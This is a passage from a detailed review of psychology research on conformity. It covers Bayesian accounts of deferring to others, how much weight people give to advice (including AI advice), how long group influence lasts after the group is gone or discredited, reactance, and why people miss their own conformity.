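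Counter-evidence adds a new term and leaves the old ones in place, so it has to outweigh them. A test that was right only 80 per cent of the time would raise her confidence in A to 42 per cent, and she would still answer B. An observer who recorded only her answers would think the test had made no difference. Oktar and Lombrozo point out that other people's opinions are usually indirect evidence. Learning that half your friends disagree with you about 5 + 5 × 5 is a reason to check your work, but the answer depends on the rules of arithmetic. You can settle the question by looking up those rules, without deciding how reliable your friends are.

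The person who complied has no mistaken belief to correct. Counter-evidence can still change her answer, because it makes her more certain of A and so willing to lose more points by saying so. But if c is more than 1 point, no amount of evidence will make her speak up.

Discrediting a source can also remove the pressure to conform. Once Asch's participants knew that the majority had followed a script, they had no reason to trust or please its members, so both models predict that they would stop giving the wrong answer.

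The Bayesian model predicts that a person will keep an accepted judgement in private but drop it when its source turns out to be worthless. So it doesn't predict that internalised conformity resists correction in general. If people keep such judgements after the source is discredited, they must either have found other evidence or failed to subtract the source's contribution.

### Why undoing an update needs a record

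Someone who remembers how she reached her belief can easily remove the influence of others from it. Suppose she was 70 per cent sure of A, and three people lowered her confidence to 15.5 per cent. When she learns that they were guessing, she adds back the 2.54 they took from her log-odds and returns to 70 per cent.

Someone who has kept only the final figure can't do this, because different histories can lead to the same number. Another person might have started at 30 per cent and also reached exactly 15.5 per cent after hearing just one person say B. If all the advice was worthless, she should return to 30 per cent and the person who heard from three people should return to 70, but neither could work this out from the 15.5 per cent alone.

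Remembering the starting point is enough only if no other evidence has arrived since. Suppose that after hearing the three, she also read a report that is right 80 per cent of the time and favours A. If she went back to 70 per cent on learning that the three were guessing, she would discard the report's evidence too. The correct figure is 90 per cent, and to reach it she needs to know how much each source contributed. A written first answer helps her remember the starting point, and even the erasable pad in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment preserved that answer until the end of the trial.

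Reasons she finds afterwards make the problem worse. Once she thinks B is probably right, she may ask herself why and think of an explanation that seems as convincing as one more person's judgement. If she counts it as new evidence, her confidence in A falls to 7 per cent. But if the explanation convinced her only because three people had already agreed on B, she has counted their agreement twice, once directly and once through the explanation. When she learns that they were guessing, she may correctly subtract all three judgements and still have only 50 per cent confidence in A. She now treats the explanation as independent support for B, although she would never have believed it without them. Such double counting is one possible reason why beliefs in some experiments persisted after their source was discredited.

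If the explanation would have convinced her anyway, she may be right to end up at 50 per cent. To tell whether it would have, she again has to know what her confidence in the explanation rests on.

### How much weight people give to advice

People often give others' judgements less weight than the Bayesian model recommends. In a common type of experiment, participants estimate a number, such as the distance between two cities, then see another person's estimate and may revise their own. Moving halfway is sensible if the two people are equally well informed and judged independently, but participants typically move only 30 to 40 per cent of the way. Mercier and Morin (2019) call this tendency egocentric discounting in *Majority rules*, a review of how people use the opinions of several others. They found it even in economic games where participants would have gained by following others.

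Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues measured the weights directly in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026). They asked 60 people to imagine they were assistant physicians choosing between two diagnoses. Participants saw one symptom and up to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians, and every source was right two-thirds of the time. Zhong and colleagues then fitted a version of the log-odds equation that multiplies each source's term by a weight. A perfect Bayesian would give every source a weight of 1. Participants gave the symptom 1.41, human advice 1.00 and AI advice 0.87, so they relied too heavily on the evidence they had seen themselves.

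In a second study, the sources differed in accuracy and 50 participants had to take this into account. The weights fell to 0.72 for the symptom and 0.30 for each kind of advice. If the person in the illustration used these weights, three independent opinions would lower her confidence from 70 to 46 per cent, whereas Bayes' rule would lower it to 15.5 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight on human advice in the first study as normative influence. This differs from the penalty for dissent, which changes what people say but not how confident they are. The weights come from participants' confidence ratings, so they could also reflect doubt that the AI was as accurate as the experimenters said. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

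Learning that others disagree often doesn't change a person's beliefs. Oktar and Lombrozo describe a study of 96 controversies in science, morality, politics and religion, in which participants learned how many people really disagreed with them. On average, disagreement was about 25 per cent more common than they had assumed, yet about three-quarters did not change their beliefs. Some of this resistance may be reasonable, since people who see a moral question as subjective have little reason to treat the number of people who disagree as evidence.

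Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit in ordinary life. According to *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants in advice experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but being too trusting outside the experiments can do them serious harm. Mercier and Morin similarly think some discounting makes sense when people can't be sure an adviser means well.

### Whether people notice copying

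Someone who overlooks copying gives a group's agreement too much weight. *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two colleagues who recommend a new coffee shop. Their recommendation seems strong until it turns out that only one of them has been there and the other is repeating what he said. Mercier and Morin would still give the second colleague's recommendation some weight, because passing it on shows that she trusts the first.

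Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, tested whether people allow for others having based their opinions on the same evidence. They told 123 participants that someone had filled a bag from one of two urns. Five-sixths of the balls in one urn were red, and five-sixths in the other were blue. Three people each looked at a ball from the bag and named the same urn. The participant then saw a ball of the colour more common in the other urn. If the three had each seen a different ball and not conferred, they are about 96 per cent likely to be right by Bayes' rule. If they had all looked at the same ball, the two urns are equally likely.

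Participants trusted the majority less when its members had seen the same ball, but Mercier and Morin note that participants still trusted it too much. In another experiment by Whalen and colleagues, the third person disagreed with the other two. Someone who disagrees after hearing the others has probably seen strong evidence, and participants sided with the majority less when the third person had heard the other two than when all three had judged separately.

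Fränken and colleagues analysed individuals as well as averages, and found that most participants ignored copying. Participants had to work out which of two planets they were on from the colour of the fish they caught and the judgements of two other players. The researchers compared each participant's answers with a naive model, which takes every judgement at face value, and with one that corrects for copying. Among 146 people who played with simulated partners, the naive model fitted 48 per cent best and the correcting model 24 per cent. When participants knew that one player could see the other's judgements, the average answer did shift in the right direction, but a minority produced that shift. This may explain why experiments that report only averages make people look more careful. The figures were 62 and 10 per cent among participants who played with real partners and knew who could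 see whose answers, but there were only 21 of them.

Repeated claims in the media can have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which people were equally confident in a conclusion whether its supporters drew on independent sources or on a single one. Mercier and Morin suggest that participants may have inferred that an expert cited by several newspapers was especially good.

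Repeating one source creates an illusion of consensus only up to a point. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. After one post on each side, participants saw nine more that all took the same side and cited either a different expert each time or the same one. The first three of these raised confidence by similar amounts in both groups. After that, confidence kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave a similar result. But Connor Desai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alister and colleagues in which only 23 per cent of participants consistently preferred independent experts.

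Discrediting a source also works less well when people overlook copying. Suppose the person in the illustration thinks that three people judged independently, when two of them were repeating the third. Her confidence will fall to 15.5 per cent. If she then learns that the third person was guessing, she will probably discount only that person's judgement and return to 30 per cent. She should return to 70 per cent, because the other two were only repeating the guess.

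### When deferring makes sense

Conformity is not in itself an error. Mercier and Morin trace the case for following a majority to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. He showed that if people choose between two options independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. In situations like the one in the illustration, a person who switches to B will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But an experimenter who arranges for the group to be wrong on every critical trial will record all these sensible switches as mistakes.

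Even in Asch's experiment, giving way can be rational under the model. If a participant thinks that he and each of the others are right 99 per cent of the time, and that they judge independently, three people who disagree with him should leave him almost certain that he is wrong. To reasonably keep his answer, he would need some explanation for their error, such as a joke or an illusion that affected everyone but him.

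Conformity can also be rational under the cost-of-dissent model, in the practical sense that the person gains more than she loses by agreeing. But her answer then misleads anyone who takes it as evidence.

Sincere deference can also mislead others. In an information cascade, people choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices and one private clue. In the standard model, once two people in a row have made the same choice, everyone after them should copy it whatever their own clue suggests, even though those two may have had misleading clues. Mercier and Morin report that real cascades are much rarer than the model implies, partly because people put too much weight on their own clues. This helps when the cascade is wrong, but cascades are more often right, and people who break away from those do worse.

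## Does the change last once the group is gone or discredited?

Under the Bayesian model, people who accept a group's judgement as evidence should keep it after the group leaves and drop it if they learn that the group knew nothing. Experiments partly support both predictions. Changed judgements often last after the group has gone, although some fade within a week. People who learn that their source was random drop many of the answers they took from it but keep others.

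### When the group leaves

Twenty of the men in Sherif's 1935 experiment judged the moving light in groups on three days and alone on a fourth. *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* lists how much each man's median estimate changed between his last group session and his solo session. Half of the medians changed by less than a fifth of an inch, and none changed by a full inch. The men's estimates did drift apart a little. In one group of three, the widest gap between members grew from a quarter of an inch to almost an inch, which is still small compared with the gaps of several inches between some of the men who had started alone.

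The group may have set the figure, but the figure may have lasted simply because people keep whatever scale they first settle on. Sherif also had four people judge the light alone in three sessions within a week, and they kept to their own ranges about as steadily.

In a later experiment, the group's influence sometimes grew after the group had gone. In Sherif's *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937), seven people each judged how far the light seemed to move alongside a confederate, who kept his estimates within an inch of a figure Sherif had chosen. Each pair had a different figure, between 2 and 8 inches. Each participant then came back and judged alone. For five of the seven, the median estimate was closer to the chosen figure alone than it had been with the confederate.

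One participant resented the confederate for repeating the same answer, and thought this had pushed his own estimates the other way. On the second day he felt more independent and believed his judgements were more accurate, but his median estimate had moved from 3.36 to 2.65 inches, towards the planted figure of 2. Sherif compared this to resisting an acquaintance's suggestion in their presence, because it is unpleasant to seem easily led, and accepting it after they have left. If he was right, people who want to make a good impression can hide their acceptance of a view as well as fake it. However, the study had only seven participants and no comparison group, so some of the movement could have come from practice.

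Sherif used the same light in all these experiments. Some of the norms that people formed with it lasted surprisingly well, although he called them fragile and expected an arbitrary norm to break down after enough judgements. *Verbal report and judgment of an unstructured stimulus* (Hood and Sherif, 1962) cites two later retests in which people judging alone kept to the estimates they had formed with others: Bovard (1948) after 28 days, and Rohrer and colleagues (1954) after a year. People were probably no longer trying to please the group a year later.

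However, some planted norms hold less well than others. In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif (1976) planted two norms, one further than the other from the norm people form naturally, and replaced the members of each group over successive generations. Participants conformed less to the more distant, and so more arbitrary, norm. Even a vague impression of the light seems to limit what people will accept.

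All these studies tested pressure removal. The participants judged without the group, but nobody had told them that the group's estimates were worthless.

### When the source turns out to be random

Edelson, Sharot and colleagues (2011), in *Following the Crowd*, added a step in which the source was discredited. People watched a film in groups of five and later answered questions about it. In a second test, they saw what the other four had supposedly answered before answering themselves. On the critical trials, which used questions the participant had previously answered correctly, all four answers were false. The 20 participants gave the false answer on 68.3 per cent of these trials. When the false answers seemed to come from a computer instead, the figure was 45.3 per cent.

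A week later, the experimenters told participants that the other people's answers had been random and asked them to answer again from memory. Participants dropped 59.2 per cent of their errors (transient errors) and repeated the other 40.8 per cent (persistent errors). Since they had originally made errors on 68.3 per cent of critical trials, persistent errors occurred on about 28 per cent of all critical trials.

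Edelson and colleagues also scanned participants' brains while they saw the false answers. When an error later persisted, the scans had shown more activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion and social signals, and a closer link between its activity and that of the hippocampus, which is central to memory. Transient errors did not show this pattern. This suggests that the false answers changed some memories when participants first saw them, but it doesn't show why participants accepted those answers. In 2014, Edelson and colleagues studied how people recover from such errors.

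Some of the 28 per cent would have been wrong without any influence, because people forget. *Social Conformity in Autism* (Lazzaro, Weidinger and colleagues, 2018) reports a version of the experiment that shows how much this matters. It took about four hours and used a list of words instead of a film. Participants studied the list together, then went to separate cubicles and took three tests on which words they had seen. In the second test, before giving each answer, they usually saw four others, supposedly from the rest of their group or from four computer programs. The experimenters said the programs were about as accurate as an average person. Before the third test, they told participants that all the answers they had been shown were random.

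The table shows the results for the 22 neurotypical (non-autistic) participants, as percentages of trials on words they got right in the first test.

| What participants saw in the second test | Wrong in the second test | Wrong in both later tests (persistent) | Wrong in the second test only (transient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wrong answers from people | 58.9 | 27.0 | 31.8 |
| Four wrong answers from computers | 44.7 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
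| No answers, during the part with people | 23.6 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| No answers, during the part with computers | 23.6 | 13.6 | 10.0 |

Persistent errors after people's answers made up 27.0 per cent of all critical trials, so the comparable figure from Edelson and colleagues is 28 per cent, not 40.8. The two experiments agree closely, despite the difference in time and material. The 22 autistic participants had a similar rate, 28.1 per cent.

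Forgetting accounts for a good part of this. When participants saw nobody's answers, they still got 12.3 per cent of the words wrong in both later tests. Lazzaro and colleagues subtracted that from 27.0 per cent, which leaves about 15 per cent of trials on which the group seems to have had a lasting effect. For computers, the same subtraction leaves 5.6 per cent, which was not quite statistically significant.

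Even the 15 per cent is probably too high. A participant might follow the group in the second test without any change to her memory, then make an ordinary slip in the third. The experimenters would count this as a persistent error because she was wrong both times. If she had seen no answers, she would have been right in the second test, and the same slip would not have counted. The 27.0 per cent therefore includes some ordinary slips that the 12.3 per cent leaves out.

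We can estimate how much difference this makes by assuming that participants slipped as often in the third test as they did unaided in the second, on 23.6 per cent of words. If slips were unrelated to conformity, they would produce persistent errors on about 14 per cent of critical trials (23.6 per cent of 58.9). If participants had conformed on every word they were going to slip on, the figure would be 23.6 per cent. The group's lasting effect would therefore be between 3 and 13 per cent of trials. Comparing all wrong answers in the third test, with and without earlier influence, would avoid the problem.

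Participants were not very sure of their persistent errors either. They rated their confidence in these errors at 53 out of 100 on average, the same as for answers they had corrected and lower than their average of 66 in the first test. Many persistent errors may have been guesses by people whose memory had become uncertain. With only two options, someone guessing would repeat the wrong answer about half the time.

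By the third test, participants had learned that the answers were random, but the answers also no longer appeared on the screen. Some of the transient errors might therefore have disappeared without the announcement. Comparing these participants with a group that took the third test without the announcement would show how much discrediting the answers adds to removing them.

The persistent errors remained after the source was discredited. But nobody told participants which answers were wrong or showed them the list again, so these experiments did not test whether the errors would survive counter-evidence.

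### Three days or six weeks

Two experiments on how long a change lasts seem to contradict each other. In the first, reported in *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014), Chinese students rated the attractiveness of faces. They rated 280 photographs on an eight-point scale, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*. After rating each face, they saw what they thought was the average rating from 200 other students. It matched their own rating a quarter of the time and otherwise differed by one, two or three points.

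The students rated the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. Their ratings had moved towards the group's at one and three days, but there was no sign of this at seven days or three months. Huang and colleagues concluded that the students had privately changed their minds for a short time, because mere compliance would not have lasted a day. They did not know why the effect ended when it did.

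Studies of ratings have to allow for changes that have nothing to do with the group. Someone who gives a face an unusually high score will probably give it a lower one next time, and if the group's average was below the first score, the group will seem to have caused the drop. Gorin, Klucharev and colleagues (2021), in *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority*, had people rate how trustworthy faces looked, see a group's rating, and rate the faces again half an hour later. Participants moved towards the group on 46 per cent of trials and away from it on 26 per cent. The group still had an effect when the researchers looked only at faces with middling first ratings, where this problem is smaller. Huang and colleagues also controlled for it.

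The effect on ratings also appears in young children. Sun and Yu (2016), in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, found that 37 six-year-olds still leaned towards their peers' supposed ratings of faces a day after seeing those ratings. No peers were present, but the children gave their ratings to an experimenter. The evidence is modest because some comparisons fell just short of statistical significance.

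In the second experiment, the change lasted at least six weeks. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, showed people patterns of paired dots. The dots seemed to form lines spreading out from the centre at 0 degrees (a radial pattern), circles at 90 degrees (a concentric pattern), and spirals at angles in between. Participants had to call each pattern radial or concentric, and the researchers measured each person's boundary, the angle at which they gave each answer half the time.

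Pairs of participants met briefly, then trained in adjacent rooms for an hour and a half. On each of 450 trials, they judged a pattern, saw what they were told was their partner's answer, then judged another pattern with the same angle. The answers came from a computer algorithm with its boundary at 60 degrees. It labelled a 50-degree pattern concentric about 12 per cent of the time, whereas an algorithm with its boundary at 45 degrees would have done so 73 per cent of the time.

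Participants judged patterns alone before and after training, without seeing anyone else's answers. The average boundary of the 21 people in this group rose from 46.5 to 56.2 degrees. Among the 17 who came back about six weeks later, the average was 46.7 degrees before training, 56.2 just after it and 55.8 when they returned. The boundary did not move significantly in people who trained alone or with a fake partner whose boundary was at 45 degrees.

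### Seeing differently or answering differently

The new boundary could mean that participants saw the patterns differently, or only that they had become readier to say "radial". To separate these possibilities, Zhan and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model, which describes how people make quick choices between two options. In this model, evidence builds up as a running total until it reaches one of two limits, and the person gives the corresponding answer. Over each short interval Δt, the total x changes as follows:

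x(t + Δt) = x(t) + vΔt + noise

The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards one of the limits. A clearly radial pattern has a strong drift towards "radial", and an ambiguous one has almost none. The starting point, z, is the total before any evidence arrives. If a partner's answer moves the starting point closer to "radial", the person needs less evidence to give that answer, which is a response bias. If the partner's answer changes the drift rate, the person takes in the evidence differently, which Zhan and colleagues call a perceptual bias.

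Both biases make the partner's answer more common, so choices alone can't distinguish them, but response times can. In the illustration below, the limit for "concentric" is 0, the limit for "radial" is 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one second. The pattern favours neither answer, and the partner has said "radial".

| Effect of the partner's answer | Starting point | Drift rate | Says "radial" | Average time to say "radial" | Average time to say "concentric" |
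|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 s | 1.00 s |
| Response bias | 1.2 | 0 | 60% | 0.85 s | 1.12 s |
| Perceptual bias | 1.0 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 s | 0.99 s |

With a response bias, answers that agree with the partner are faster than answers that don't. With a perceptual bias, they take equally long.

Zhan and colleagues fitted ten versions of the model to participants' second judgements in each training trial. In the best version, the partner's answer and the participant's own earlier confidence each affected both the starting point and the drift rate. Among people whose partner had the shifted boundary, the partner's answer had a clear effect on the drift rate and a weaker, less certain one on the starting point. Zhan and colleagues concluded that the partner had changed perception more than response bias. But among people whose partner had the normal boundary, the two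 effects were about the same size.

The model also does not identify what lasted for six weeks, because Zhan and colleagues fitted it only to judgements made during training, moments after participants had seen the partner's answer. They did not fit it to the solo tests that showed the lasting change.

Drift rate can change without a pattern looking any different. If people learn to count a 50-degree spiral as radial rather than concentric, the same visual impression becomes evidence for "radial", and the drift changes direction. People can also learn where others draw the line between blue and green without seeing any colour differently. Participants may have treated the partner's answers as lessons in how to use the words "radial" and "concentric". They became no better or worse at telling the angles apart, which fits this interpretation.

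Zhan and colleagues partly addressed the problem by first training another 20 people for several days, playing a sound whenever they made a mistake. These people had learned where the correct boundary was, yet an hour and a half with a biased partner still moved it by an average of 5.6 degrees, compared with 9.75 degrees for people without this training. The researchers did not test whether the smaller shift lasted.

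### Why one change faded and the other lasted

The most obvious difference between the two experiments is repetition. The students in Huang and colleagues' experiment saw one group rating for each of 280 faces. For the group's influence to last a week, they would have had to retain hundreds of separate adjustments. Zhan and colleagues' participants had only one thing to learn, because all 450 answers they saw reflected the same boundary.

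They also practised applying the new boundary alone. Soon after training, and before they returned six weeks later, they judged 180 patterns without seeing the partner's answers. Members of Sherif's groups also had repeated practice, giving a hundred estimates in each session. Practice of this kind could turn another person's judgement into a habit that no longer depends on remembering what that person said.

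The lack of a right answer can't explain the difference by itself. No attractiveness rating is correct, but Sherif's light didn't move, so no estimate above zero was correct either, and the estimates in Rohrer and colleagues' experiment lasted a year. It may matter more whether people have their own basis for judging. A student who sees a face again still has the same taste, which will tend to produce the same rating as before. Someone looking at a point of light in the dark has little to go on except the scale they used last time.

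Other results fit this explanation. Sherif's participants converged less closely if they had already formed a scale alone, and training with correct feedback reduced the influence of Zhan and colleagues' fake partner. In the main group, the people whose confidence best matched their accuracy also shifted least, straight after training and six weeks later. But the face and dot experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether the explanation is right. Researchers could test the role of repetition directly by showing the group's rating of each face once to some people and many times to others, then retesting everyone after a week.

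### Whether persistence reveals the motive

Researchers often treat a lasting change as private conformity and a temporary one as public conformity. Lazzaro and colleagues use these labels for persistent and transient errors. It does not follow that the persistent errors began as informational influence or that the transient ones began as normative influence.

A transient error can be purely informational. Someone who trusted the other four people's memory has good reason to return to her own answer when she learns that theirs were random. Participants in this experiment also answered in separate cubicles, so they had less reason than Asch's participants to fear what the others would think.

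The comparison with computers does not settle the question. People's answers produced significantly more persistent errors than computers' did, but not significantly more transient ones. Lazzaro and colleagues took this as a sign that the special effect of other people was limited to lasting errors. If so, the effect is hard to explain as a temporary wish to fit in. But among the neurotypical participants, the gap between people and computers was 7.8 percentage points for persistent errors and 6.3 for transient ones. With 22 participants, that small difference could easily be chance. The computers also gave answers without reasons, so the results may not apply to advice from modern AI.

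A lasting change can also begin with normative influence. Zhan and colleagues trained another 20 people with the same algorithm, but told them that the answers came from an adviser chosen from earlier participants, not from a partner in the next room. Their boundary moved by 4.9 degrees, about half the 9.75 degrees for people who thought they had a live partner. Zhan and colleagues attributed the difference to normative influence, such as comparing oneself with the partner or wanting to return the favour when the partner seemed to agree.

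If the researchers are right, about half of the shift in the main experiment was normative. Almost all of the shift remained six weeks later, so much of the normative part must have lasted too. But people may also trust someone more, or pay them more attention, after just meeting them, which would make some of the difference informational. The researchers did not retest the people with the absent adviser after six weeks, so we don't know whether their smaller change would have lasted as well.

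Some lasting influence may come from neither motive. Hood and Sherif had each of 24 male students wait in a dark room while another man, a confederate, finished estimating how far the light moved. The confederate gave 18 estimates, either between 1 and 5 inches or between 6 and 10, and left before the student began. The students' median estimate was 3.98 inches if they had overheard the low numbers and 6.79 if they had overheard the high ones. When they said afterwards how far the light had usually seemed to move, their answers closely matched these estimates, so they were probably reporting what they saw.

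The students had no need to please a stranger who had left, and they did not consider him a good source. Only one of the 24 thought his estimates were accurate, one was unsure, and the other 22 thought he had guessed too high or too low. Yet they still seem to have used his numbers as a scale for their own judgements. Most students greatly underestimated how often those judgements fell within his range. Telling them he was unreliable would probably have achieved little, since they already thought so and didn't realise how much he had influenced them.

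A test given after the influence can show that a person still holds a judgement, but not why they first adopted it. To find that out, experimenters have to vary the motive at the start. They could have some people answer in public and others in private, or reward only some of them for accuracy, then discredit the source for half of each group and retest everyone alone. Kelman's 1958 experiment came closest to this, but he never discredited the source.

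## Why does accepted influence meet so little resistance?

The students in Hood and Sherif's experiment could hardly resist an influence they hadn't noticed. The same reasoning may explain more broadly why accepted views last. People who feel pressured to agree resist, sometimes without realising it, so their agreement is unstable. A view they have accepted feels like their own opinion, so they feel no pressure to resist.

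The claim that accepted influence meets little resistance is partly true by definition, because if someone has accepted a view, any resistance she put up has failed. To be testable, the hypothesis has to include more than this. It could mean that people resist information less than pressure before they have made up their minds. It could also mean that nothing in a persuaded person works to undo the change, whereas something does in a person who has only gone along.

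"Unconscious resistance" can also mean two different things, which need separate evidence. One is an automatic urge to do the opposite of what someone else wants. The other is an older attitude that survives underneath a new one and pulls the person back to their earlier view.

### Reactance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, the urge to resist or do the opposite when one's freedom to choose what to do or think seems threatened. According to the theory, people want to restore a freedom they believe they have when someone threatens it, and the most direct way is to do what that person is trying to prevent. The urge grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat, and people who never thought they had a choice don't feel it.

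If the newcomer's manager tells her that she must say six weeks, she may insist on ten, or even say twelve. If her colleagues only mention that similar projects took six weeks, they leave the decision to her. But reactance depends on whether she feels that her freedom to decide is threatened, and normative influence doesn't always feel more threatening than informational influence. An expert can give sound advice in a bullying tone, and a friend's unspoken hope that she will agree may not feel like a threat.

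Reactance could explain why the pupils in Kelman's comic-book study changed their private attitudes least when the pressure to agree was strongest. Another possible explanation is that pupils who had been promised a reward could tell themselves they were writing for the reward, so they had no need to change their minds.

A related idea is that people defend themselves once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. A shopper may enjoy a stranger's compliment on a coat but ignore the same words from a salesperson. This can be sensible, because a salesperson who praises every coat gives no information about this one. If the shopper only discounts the praise, her opinion of the coat stays the same, whereas reactance could make her like it less. To show reactance, researchers therefore need to find people moving away from the view being urged on them, and two sets of experiments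 seemed to find this happening automatically.

### Can reactance happen without awareness?

Tanya Chartrand, Amy Dalton and Gavan Fitzsimons reported the better-known experiments in *Nonconscious relationship reactance* (2007). Chartrand and Fitzsimons are married, and according to their university's *Nagging Spouse?* article in Duke Today, the research began because she wanted to understand why he so often did the opposite of what she wanted.

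In the first experiment, participants named two controlling people in their lives, one who wanted them to work hard and one who wanted them to have fun. A computer then repeatedly flashed one of the names too quickly for them to notice. Participants shown the name of the person who wanted them to work hard did significantly worse on a set of anagrams than those shown the other name. A second experiment also measured how prone each participant was to reactance in general. Those less prone to it adopted the goal of the person whose name they had been shown, while those more prone to it went against that goal.

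Laran, Dalton and Andrade (2011), in *The Curious Case of Behavioral Backlash*, reported five experiments on brand names and advertising slogans. People spent less after seeing the name of the retailer Walmart, which they associate with saving money, but more after seeing its slogan, "Save money. Live better." Laran and colleagues proposed that people automatically correct for slogans because they recognise them, unlike brand names, as attempts to persuade.

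If these results are right, people can resist pressure without knowing it, but that wouldn't show that people don't resist views they have accepted. Chartrand and colleagues compared the names of two controlling people, and participants hadn't accepted a view from either of them. The comparison also can't show whether one name made people work less or the other made them work more. Walmart's name is closer to an influence that people don't resist, but seeing a brand name is not the same as being persuaded that saving money is wise.

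Morrison, Wheeler and Smeesters (2007), in *Significant other primes and behavior*, addressed the question more directly by considering whether participants already shared the other person's goal. Participants who were motivated to respond to social cues adopted the goal whether or not they already shared it, while the others adopted it only if they did. This fits the idea that people don't resist what they already accept, although failing to adopt a goal is not the same as resisting it.

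All three papers rely on priming, in which a brief or incidental cue changes what people do next, and other researchers have often failed to replicate priming findings. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 attempts to repeat 49 priming findings as exactly as possible. Of the 18 attempts that involved an original researcher, 12 succeeded, but none of the 52 independent attempts did. The average effect was 0.002 standard deviations in the independent attempts (95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.03), compared with 0.40 when an original researcher took part.

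Defenders of priming reply that its effects depend on small details of the setting, which the original researchers may understand better. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that an effect has doubtful value if only its discoverers can produce it, under conditions nobody can specify. The independent results are also hard to attribute to bad luck or small samples, because the confidence interval rules out all but a small average effect.

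The main evidence on the other side is *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which combined 351 studies, found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations and concluded that the effect is real. *Priming* (Replication Index, 2026), a critical blog post, objects that an average of selectively published studies has the same bias as the studies. Only three of the 224 reports in the analysis had registered their plans in advance, and according to Replication Index the effects in those three averaged close to zero. Three reports are too few to settle the matter, but their results agree with the independent replications. About 84 per cent of the effects in the analysis also came from cues that participants could see, so even a sound average would be weak evidence about names flashed too quickly to read.

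Because priming experiments have a poor record, an explanation of why some influence lasts can't rely much on automatic reactance, though these particular results may still be true. The case for reactance that people can feel and describe doesn't depend on priming. But even a felt urge to resist can mislead, as it did the man in Sherif's experiment who resented the confederate.

### When the old attitude remains

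Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler offered a different account of hidden resistance in 2000. In their dual-attitudes model, a new attitude can override the old one without erasing it, leaving the person with two evaluations of the same thing. Most theories had assumed that the new attitude replaces the old one. The implicit attitude comes to mind automatically. The explicit attitude takes some effort to retrieve, and the person endorses it only if she has the capacity to retrieve it and it overrides the implicit one.

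A man who has enjoyed smoking for years may become convinced that it is a bad habit. If someone asks him about it when he has time to think, he sincerely says that smoking is bad. But if someone offers him a cigarette while he is tired and busy, his old liking may come to mind first.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that studies that only ask people for their attitudes may exaggerate how easily those attitudes change. This objection applies to Kelman's questionnaires, since a student could sincerely report a new opinion on segregation and still have an older automatic reaction. The model applies less clearly to judgements of fact, such as those about Asch's lines or the length of a project. People may have a first impression of these, but it need not involve liking or disliking.

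The model doesn't support the hypothesis in the expected way, because the hidden old attitude belongs to the person who has sincerely changed her mind. Someone who merely complies still holds her old attitude explicitly in private and knows that she disagrees, so her resistance isn't unconscious. On this model, even internalised change can leave behind an old attitude that pulls against the new one, and the pull should be most noticeable when the person is hurried or distracted. Removing the social pressure wouldn't reveal it, because she would still give her new view in private if she had time to think.

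"Resistance" is also probably the wrong word. The smoker's old liking would come back just as easily if he had changed his mind after reading the medical research alone. It is left over from years of experience and is not a reaction against anyone's influence.

Critics of the model explain the same observations without two separate attitudes. In one rival account, people have a single evaluation in memory, which comes to mind automatically, and what they say also reflects other thoughts, such as a wish to make a good impression. If so, the smoker may never have changed his attitude, and a gap between his first reaction and his stated view could indicate compliance. In a meta-cognitive model, he has both associations, "smoking is good" and "smoking is bad", along with a record of which one he considers true. His old association can still affect him when he fails to recall that he has rejected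 it. Other psychologists doubt that automatic reactions are so stable, and think people form at least some of their attitudes on the spot, from whatever the situation brings to mind.

These disagreements matter for detecting internalised conformity. Researchers often measure implicit attitudes by timing how quickly people connect something with good or bad words. Suppose a person says she agrees with her group but is slow to connect its view with good words. She may have sincerely changed her mind, according to the dual-attitudes and meta-cognitive models, or she may just be saying what the group wants to hear, according to the single-attitude model. The gap between her stated and implicit attitudes can't show which is true, so researchers would also need evidence about her private opinion.

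### Why people miss their own conformity

Better evidence for the hypothesis comes from five studies of how people judge their own conformity and other people's. In *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007) argued that people judge themselves by looking inward for any thought of fitting in, but judge others more by what they do. If social influence works without producing such a thought, people who look inward won't notice the influence.

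In one study, 44 Princeton students voted on 18 policy proposals for their university and others like it. For each proposal, they were told whether a panel of Princeton undergraduates supported it, but the experimenters had assigned the panel's positions at random. After voting, the students saw their votes beside the panel's and rated from 1 to 7 how much the panel had influenced them. They then rated another participant, whose record was really their own with the agreements moved to different proposals. They gave themselves 3.07 on average and the other participant 3.61, although both records showed the same number of agreements with the panel. They also remembered agreeing with the panel on 9.91 proposals on average, compared with 10.98 for the other participant.

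The students said they had based their ratings of themselves far more on their recollected thoughts than on their votes. When rating the other participant, they said they had given thoughts and votes about equal weight. This difference is partly reasonable, because they knew their own thoughts and could only guess at someone else's.

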